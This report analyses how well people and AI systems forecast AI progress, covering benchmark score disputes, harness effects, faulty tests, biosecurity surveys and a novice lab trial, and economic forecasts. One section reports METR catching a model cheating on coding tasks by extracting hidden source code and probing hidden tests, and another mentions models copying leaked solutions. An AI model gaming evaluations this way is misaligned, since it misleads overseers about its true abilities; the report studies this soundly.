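ForecastBench is itself an AI benchmark, and people have forecast when AI will beat the superforecasters' score on it. In a LEAP survey that FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In October 2025, FRI had extrapolated the models' scores linearly and projected parity with superforecasters in November 2026. Parity is an easier target than a clear win, and people still disagree about whether AI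 has reached it, but so far the linear projection looks more accurate than any of the three human medians.

### Can AI forecast AI progress?

Neither contest shows how well AI systems forecast AI capabilities. AI was one of 17 subject categories in the Metaculus tournament, and Metaculus published no separate result for it. Some technology questions were about business, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by March. A system could forecast such events well and still be poor at predicting what next year's models will be able to do.

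In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. They asked six AI models whether each advance would happen, when, and by which method.

The models were poor at predicting whether an advance would happen. GPT-5.4, the newest, was right 49.1% of the time, about the same as chance. It was much better at identifying the successful method from four options, choosing correctly 79.2% of the time. All six models tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months.

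The yes-or-no questions were unusually specific, which may explain some of the failures, since a model could predict a field's general direction and still get the details wrong. The researchers made the false statements by altering details of real results. In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether a study would find that a type of drug strengthened the pain relief from opioids in mice without increasing certain side effects.

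The researchers also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background evidence. People did better on all three kinds of question:

| Question | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 73.0% correct | 52.5% correct |
| Which method will work? | 67.0% correct | 40.0% correct |
| When? (1 is perfect) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

This is the most direct comparison of people and AI on forecasting AI research, but GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, was a poor choice of model for 2026. It got 53.0% right on the full set of questions about methods, far below GPT-5.4, so a newer model might well have matched the people on that task. It is less clear that a newer model would have matched them at predicting whether advances would happen, because GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4o on the full set of those questions.

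The people may also have had an advantage because many of the advances had already happened when they answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered a result.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would reach 83%. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. One question is weak evidence, but the models' other errors about dates were in the same direction. A funder who replaced a crowd of human forecasters with an AI model could still act too late if both make conservative forecasts.

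### What people can still add

People can judge whether a new method will change the trend. When Steinhardt forecast the 2023 MATH score, he allowed for slower progress after Minerva's jump and came much closer to the result than a straight line would have. Judgement can also make a forecast worse. LEAP's experts expected time horizons to grow much more slowly in 2026, but one new model almost reached their median forecast for December in May. An adjustment is easier to trust when the forecaster states its reason and its size in points, as Steinhardt did, because others can then check it.

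People can also work out which results a question counts. A trend fitted to scores from a simple harness is the wrong one to use if the best public result counts. Human forecasters aren't always this careful. Epoch AI found that some people in the AI Digest survey had forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch considers roughly the highest possible score. Others had started from a SWE-bench Verified score that o3 had already beaten. AI systems may soon be good at catching such mistakes, since the question's text usually contains the necessary facts.

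The hardest part of forecasting is deciding how wide the range should be. A fitted curve's margin of error usually assumes that the trend will continue. The method Pimpale and colleagues used for their 2026 forecasts had a root mean squared error of 9.5 points in their tests. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval should extend about 12 points (1.28 × 9.5) on either side of the forecast, giving 75–99% for SWE-bench Verified and 54–78% for Cybench. The SWE-bench result fell inside its interval, but the Cybench result, 82%, was above the upper limit. The tests had covered periods as short as two months, so a careful forecaster would have used a wider range for a forecast almost a year ahead.

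How much to widen the trend line's interval is a matter of judgement, and past errors over the same length of time are the best guide. An organisation that commissions forecasts could record the trend line's prediction and interval before asking its forecasters, then score them alongside the human answers. After a few years it would know whether its forecasters did better than the trend line, and by how much.

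## When the score is disputed or the benchmark runs out

Comparing forecasters with a trend line requires agreement on the actual result, and in 2026 people often disagreed about it. A score can depend on the software around the model, how the testers treat cheating, and errors in the test. A test can also become too easy to give a usable score. These problems can make a forecast look better or worse than it was, and leave a decision-maker unsure whether AI has passed a threshold.

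### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and it is scored on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the lower-scoring Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result.

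OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The gain was 25 points, compared with 37 for Astra on a different set of games, so forecasters can't add a fixed allowance for a better harness.

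Suppose a question had asked whether the best ARC-AGI-3 score would pass 80% by the end of September 2026, without naming a harness. The answer is yes with the Provider Adapter and no with the Standard harness. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. For a forecaster who gave 30%, the scores are reversed, so the choice of harness determines which of them appears more skilled.

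A company that had promised a new safeguard once scores passed 80% would face the same ambiguity, but it could choose which score to use based on the safeguard's purpose. If the safeguard is meant to limit what customers can do with the model, the company should use the score measured with the settings customers get, which in OpenAI's own products include both features. ARC Prize, by contrast, keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

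Both scores are legitimate, but it is easy to compare the wrong ones. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise was 55 points instead of 92. A trend line based on the mismatched scores would be much too steep.

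Changes in testing conditions can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 40% for FrontierMath in 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But the survey's starting figure for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, while the result came from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI scored o3 at only about 18.7%, so people who answered after o3's release started from a figure roughly 5 points too high. In November 2025, Epoch AI also gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they kept running out (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The high starting figure probably raised the forecasts and the larger token allowance probably raised the result, so some of the close match was luck.

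### Runs in which the model cheats

METR estimates a model's time horizon from its success on over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it put code into its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

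The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 | no |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 | yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given | yes |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting the runs as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks legitimately. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding bugs. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

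Cotra's median forecast for the record at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. If a question had asked whether Sol would pass 24 hours, a forecaster who gave a 20% chance would get a Brier score of 0.04 under METR's standard rule and 0.64 under either of the other rules. A question that names METR's published figure would normally follow the standard rule, which avoids a dispute over the answer but doesn't make the answer a good measure of ability.

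Results under the standard rule also depend on how much cheating METR catches. If its checks improve, a model's measured time horizon can fall even though the model hasn't changed. METR thinks its prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. Anyone forecasting the time horizon is therefore partly forecasting how future models will behave and how well METR's checks will work.

METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, rather than any one row of the table, to judge that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. A company whose plan took effect at 40 hours would have had to make a similar judgement, because the three estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

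### Errors in the test

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By the time Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June, that share had risen to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems of the original 350.

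Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. A system that solved the 31 sound problems and got no credit for the other 19 would have scored 62% on the original test. The real maximum was probably somewhat higher, because a faulty problem can still have a usable answer. But the median forecast on Manifold in February, a score of 60–70%, was close to the maximum on the uncorrected test.

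GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected problems. The February traders had therefore predicted neither the progress in AI nor the repair of the test, and we can't tell from the final score how much each contributed. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the same models on the original and corrected problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. The correction would therefore have affected a forecasting question about the score more than one about which company would lead. People who compare scores from before and after the correction will overestimate recent progress. The news site The Decoder compared a Tier 4 score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026 with about 75% for GPT-5.5 in June, after the correction.

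OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These made up about 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which would have limited scores to about 41% when the record was already above 80%.

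If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score was about 84%. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 88% for the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 80.9%. Earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%, so Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall. OpenAI's higher figure makes that explanation more plausible.

Faulty tests can't be the full explanation, though, because 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's pooled runs had been solved by at least one model. Memorisation may account for some of the extra solutions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the original fixes from their training data. A model that has memorised the exact fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects every other correct answer. Forecasters therefore needed to know how much faulty tests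 lowered scores and how much leaked solutions raised them.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also adopted it for its public dashboard and wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it expected a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company has withdrawn its recommendation. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

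OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding tests people trust. The Decoder suggests that leaked solutions may have made OpenAI's rivals look better on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, anyone who followed OpenAI's advice in February and wrote a forecasting question about SWE-bench Pro soon had a question about a test that OpenAI, its best-known supporter, had abandoned.

Some benchmarks change without a clear break between versions. Epoch AI notes that a July 2025 update to OSWorld changed most of its tasks, and that its maintainers later rewrote the instructions for another tenth. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live information from the web. Forecasters who predicted the year-end score at the start of 2025 couldn't have seen the version of the test that would produce it.

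### Benchmarks that run out

METR considers its estimates of 50% time horizons unreliable above 16 hours. It makes these estimates by fitting a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well if the model fails a fair number of the longest tasks. If it solves most of them, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and small changes in a few runs can change the estimate a lot.

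METR can still report that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours. That is enough to settle whether the record will pass 12 hours, but not whether it will pass 40. The organisers could cancel the 40-hour question and leave it out of everyone's score, but doing so can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the true horizon will pass 40 hours. If it does, METR probably won't be able to confirm it, so there is an 80% chance that the organisers will cancel the question. If it doesn't, there is only a 10% chance of cancellation. The chance that the question resolves yes is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, and the chance that it resolves no is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Only these cases count, so the forecast with the best expected score is

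0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63) = 9%.

A company that would prepare at a 20% chance would do nothing after seeing a forecast of 9%, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 30%. Cancelling questions in this way also removes many cases of fast progress from the forecasters' record, so a crowd that tends to underestimate progress will look more accurate than it is.

FrontierMath Tier 4 reached its limit more simply, because models solved nearly all of its problems. The main score excludes the two public problems among the 43 corrected ones, so Astra's 97.6% means it missed one of 41. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a test that Epoch AI began on 29 September. A forecast of the next record on this benchmark would therefore be useless.

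### Writing better questions

The easiest remedy is to name the evaluator, the harness and the version of the test in the question. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses, so a question writer can specify either one or ask about both. The question should also specify which system counts. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the product's safety mechanism passed about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. People would disagree about whether to count the result as Fable's score.

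A question that names an evaluator depends on that evaluator's decisions and independence. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and adjusted past scores. Each problem was worth about 2 points, enough to change the answer to a question with a close threshold. The question writer can use the corrected scores or keep the original version with its known errors, but should choose before forecasting begins. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on Sol, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

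Epoch AI has tried to avoid some of these problems with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, AI systems must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. This removes the risk of a wrong answer key, although someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. In the official runs, Epoch AI allows one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and it separately labels solutions found in other ways. The forecasting question is therefore clear, but nobody knows how many of the problems are within reach, so a score of 30% would be hard to interpret.

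If organisers ask about five benchmarks and have to cancel one question, they still have four results. But forecasters have less time for each question, and the benchmarks may share a fault. OpenAI found serious problems in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which was based on the design of the original SWE-bench.

Forecasting an index further reduces the effect of one faulty test, but an index can hide differences in the ability that a decision depends on. In September, Epoch AI gave Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led on software, 167 to 164. A security team concerned about AI-written code would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking. Another Epoch AI page gives Astra 167, so a question about whether the record will reach 167 needs to name the page.

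Forecasters can also predict when a benchmark will saturate, which helps test designers know when to have a replacement ready. But saturation is hard to define. If it means a score of 90%, faulty problems can put that score out of reach, as they might have on the original Tier 4. If it means an announcement by the evaluator, forecasters also have to guess when the evaluator will decide the test is no longer useful.

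Organisers can appoint a panel to settle disputes that nobody foresaw. The panel could examine Sol's cheating runs, for instance, and judge whether the model had shown the ability in question. Panels cost money and take time, and their verdicts add uncertainty. If a panel gets one verdict in ten wrong, even a forecaster who knows the truth should say 90% instead of 100%, and can expect a Brier score of 0.09 instead of 0. Organisers can reduce the cost by using a panel only if the named source fails to settle the question.

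### The calculator rule in the MATH forecasts

People often object that detailed rules make a question easier to resolve but less relevant to what they want to know. The 2023 dispute over whether to count GPT-4's MATH score with code is a useful test of this objection, because the answer determined whether Metaculus' forecast for 2024 was already too low.

In early 2022, a commenter on one Metaculus question about the MATH benchmark stated that calculators were not allowed, but the text of another MATH question did not include this rule. The rule made the problems harder. It also kept the comparison with people fair, because the people whose scores serve as the human baseline had worked without calculators. One defender of the rule did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of MMLU's source exams allow them.

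The stricter rule made the question more relevant to a researcher studying unaided mathematical reasoning, but the score with code was more useful to a teacher wondering whether a chatbot could do students' homework. The objection therefore applies to precise rules whose conditions don't match the decision, not to precise rules in general. A question that explicitly allows code is as easy to resolve as one that forbids it, and the organisers could have asked about both conditions with little extra effort.

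The objection is stronger for long-range questions, because question writers must choose the conditions before they know how people will use the technology. A rule against running code would have seemed natural in 2021, but in 2026 Epoch AI gives every model Python as a standard part of its FrontierMath test. A 2021 question that banned code could still resolve cleanly, but on a condition that few users would care about.

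A question writer could instead ask for the best score with whatever tools the developer normally provides to customers. This wording would keep up with product changes, but somebody would have to judge what "normally" means. Naming the harness is usually better for a forecast one year ahead. If the forecast has to remain useful for three years or more, the looser wording with a named judge may be worth the occasional dispute.

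## From a benchmark score to a real-world effect

Even a perfectly worded benchmark question produces a forecast of a score, not of the real-world effect a decision-maker cares about. A foundation worried about epidemics needs to know both how likely AI is to reach a given score on a virology test and how much more likely an epidemic becomes if it does. People often merge these two forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that predictions of AI's economic effects unavoidably combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how it will spread through the economy.

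The two forecasts fit together like this:

P(effect) = P(score) × P(effect if score) + P(no score) × P(effect if no score)

Almost all the evidence on forecasters' accuracy concerns P(score). The conditional probabilities are harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have followed from a score that AI didn't reach, and many effects are rare or take years to appear. Like the answers in a conditional tree, these probabilities also don't isolate cause and effect. If AI passes a hard virology test next year, it will probably have improved in many other ways too, and a sensible forecaster will include the effects of those improvements in the estimate.

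### What experts expected in biology

In 2025, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. It also asked how their estimates would change under thirteen scenarios about what language models can do. One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well someone can troubleshoot a virology experiment.

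The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of an event killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. The increase in risk raises expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

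Most respondents didn't think AI would match the virologists until after 2030. But FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, checked and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

The baseline of 0.3% makes sense only if the experts thought an early pass was unlikely. Suppose they put the risk without it at 0.2%. They must then have given the early pass a chance of about 8%, because

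0.08 × 1.5% + 0.92 × 0.2% = 0.3%.

Even if they thought there was no risk at all without the pass, its chance couldn't have been above 20%. (The published figures are medians of separate answers, so no single expert need have held exactly these views.)

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now 1.5%. But AI could have passed the test so early for two reasons. It may be more advanced in biology generally than the experts realised, which would support the higher figure. Or the test may require less of the skill that makes a virologist dangerous than they assumed, in which case passing it should raise the estimate by less. The experts had to answer before anyone knew which explanation was right.

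The study also covered safeguards, but in a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their leading models' weights private and stopped users from using prompts to bypass the models' restrictions, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This comparison is more useful to a government than the risk figure alone, but it still rests on expert judgement.

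Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would hardly test any of these numbers. The chance that 2028 passes without one is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. It would take about 90 consecutive years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by three to one. Researchers therefore need to measure something that happens more often.

### A trial with novices

One such measure is whether people with almost no training can do the laboratory work with AI's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned half to use only the web and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The models included o3, which had matched the virologists.

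Participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and materials but no instructions. The main outcome was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) managed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups did much worse than expected. FRI had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their predictions with the outcome.

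| Completed all three core tasks | Web only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters in the earlier study underestimated AI on the virology test, but in this study they overestimated it in the laboratory. The virologists made the largest errors despite knowing the most about the work, but there were only 17 of them, so it is uncertain how much worse they did than the other forecasters.

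The trial is weak evidence that language models made no difference. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead, with a success rate of 7.8%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group that had them, 68.8% of people completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059), and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the group with the models reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing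 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

### Why o3 could pass the test and help so little

Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because experts write the VCT's questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and participants struggled to get usable answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

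Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so asking too few questions doesn't fully explain the results.

None of this contradicts the 1.5% estimate, which covers anyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists, who could make much better use of expert advice than undergraduates. The estimate is also for 2028, and the trial's models were more than a year old by late 2026. But the trial weakens the argument that a model that passes the VCT enables most beginners to do this kind of work.

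The study's conditions could have made success easier or harder than in real life. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, whereas someone working in secret would have to obtain everything and connect all the steps. But participants had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home.

### How much forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

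Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A trial like this could therefore influence a biosecurity budget, although even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double the estimated risk.

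They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so we don't know whether these forecasts are too low, as many forecasts of benchmark scores have been.

The first round of this survey is also weak evidence that people change their minds less than they say they will. FRI ran it after o3's VCT result was public, and the median estimate of the risk was still 0.3%. In the earlier study, experts had said that such a result would raise it to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because different people took part, some may not have known about o3, and the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if the difference is real, a funder shouldn't treat a conditional forecast as a reliable guide to what the same experts will advise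 once the score is known.

### Faster AI research and its consequences

AI systems that do AI research might likewise score high on research tasks without speeding up AI progress much, and progress might speed up without transforming society. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, reports the results of a small pilot in which METR and FRI asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, about each step.

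The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better methods. The increase from an older model to a newer one is the factor by which developers would have had to multiply the older model's computing power to match the newer model without changing methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold.

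Forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Tripling the pace of growth is a demanding condition because growth compounds. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have to grow 125-fold a year (5 × 5 × 5) during those two years.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
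|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, because the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' medians narrows from 12 points to 2.5. Nearly all of that change comes from the superforecasters, so a funder who already shared the experts' view would learn little from the result. With so few people, one or two different answers could have moved either median substantially.

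Neither group thought they would learn much about acceleration from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. One participant added that RE-Bench doesn't capture the novelty and open-ended planning that AI research needs. METR sees the contrast with the month-long projects as partial support for using longer tasks.

The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each extreme event, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median estimate was at least 36 times the superforecasters'. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. If two people start at 18% and 0.5% and both double their estimates, they end at 36% and 1%, and the first estimate is still 36 times the second.

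The experts mostly assumed that a threefold acceleration meant artificial general intelligence, which they expected to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the extreme events. An accurate forecast of AI's research abilities would do little to settle this dispute. METR calls the findings only suggestive, and notes that its experts don't represent AI specialists in general.

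### Economists' forecasts under slow and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues asked a much larger group about the same distinction. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast the US economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, which is a much stricter condition than reaching a benchmark score. The scenarios describe abilities, and respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt them.

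| Scenario for 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of annual growth in 2030 | Median forecast of annual growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Without assuming any scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5% in both years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the extra percentage point of growth under rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55%, and AI would cause roughly half of the decline.

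The economists explained in writing why highly capable AI might not raise growth further. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to increase productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population holds growth back. Some also thought that rapid progress could cause unrest or lead many people to stop working.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist's 80% interval for economic growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Knowing what AI could do in 2030 would still leave the economists unsure whether the economy would be growing slowly or faster than it has for decades.

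### How much disagreement remains once the scenario is fixed

Karger and colleagues measured this with a standard formula, in which the total variance of the forecasts equals the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' average forecasts. They then split the variance within scenarios into each person's own uncertainty and the differences between people. The table gives the shares for economists and AI experts combined.

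| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 79.1% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement between people within a scenario | 15.5% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| Differences between scenarios | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

If someone could tell these experts in advance which scenario would occur, about 95% of the variance in their growth forecasts would remain. Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds 1.5 points to growth. The variance between scenarios is then

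0.14 × 0.86 × 1.5² = 0.27.

The total variance for 2050 is about 5, so the scenarios account for about 5% of it. Even if rapid progress had a 50% chance, they would account for only about 11%. The scenarios would matter much more to someone who expected rapid progress to add 10 percentage points to growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* therefore concludes that experts disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and less about how fast it will arrive. The method probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so people who disagree about which of those two is coming appear to disagree about effects. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so forecasts for 2050 depend partly on how much people expect AI to improve in the following twenty years. But this second problem hardly affects the forecasts for 2030, where disagreement within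 scenarios is still almost three times as important as differences between them.

FRI's LEAP panel received a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast slightly lower growth if it happened (3.0% in 2030, compared with 3.3%). Views about AI's abilities can evidently change a good deal without changing views about their effects.

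All of these shares describe what experts believe, and the experts could be wrong in the same direction. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, more than twice the top of the economists' interval. They offer it as an illustration, not a prediction, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful people think AI will be. But if growth reached even half that rate, a government that had planned around the economists' median would be badly unprepared.

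### Do benchmarks overstate AI's effects or understate them?

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check quickly, so a model can score well without being very useful. In March 2026, METR examined solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems that had passed the benchmark's tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. If that rate held for all passing solutions, a score of 80% would mean AI had produced an acceptable repair for about 40% of the problems. METR cautions that the agents received no human feedback, and that feedback would probably have made some of the rejected work acceptable.

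The laboratory trial also suggests that tests overstate what AI can do in practice, but forecasters have sometimes underestimated real effects. In 2025, AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and OpenAI's biological risk level. Discounting every benchmark forecast on the grounds that tests overstate AI's abilities would have made both errors worse.

Evidence from inside the companies also suggests large effects. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. That gain is far smaller than the eightfold increase in code, and the estimate depends on Anthropic's own data and on how much the additional code is worth.

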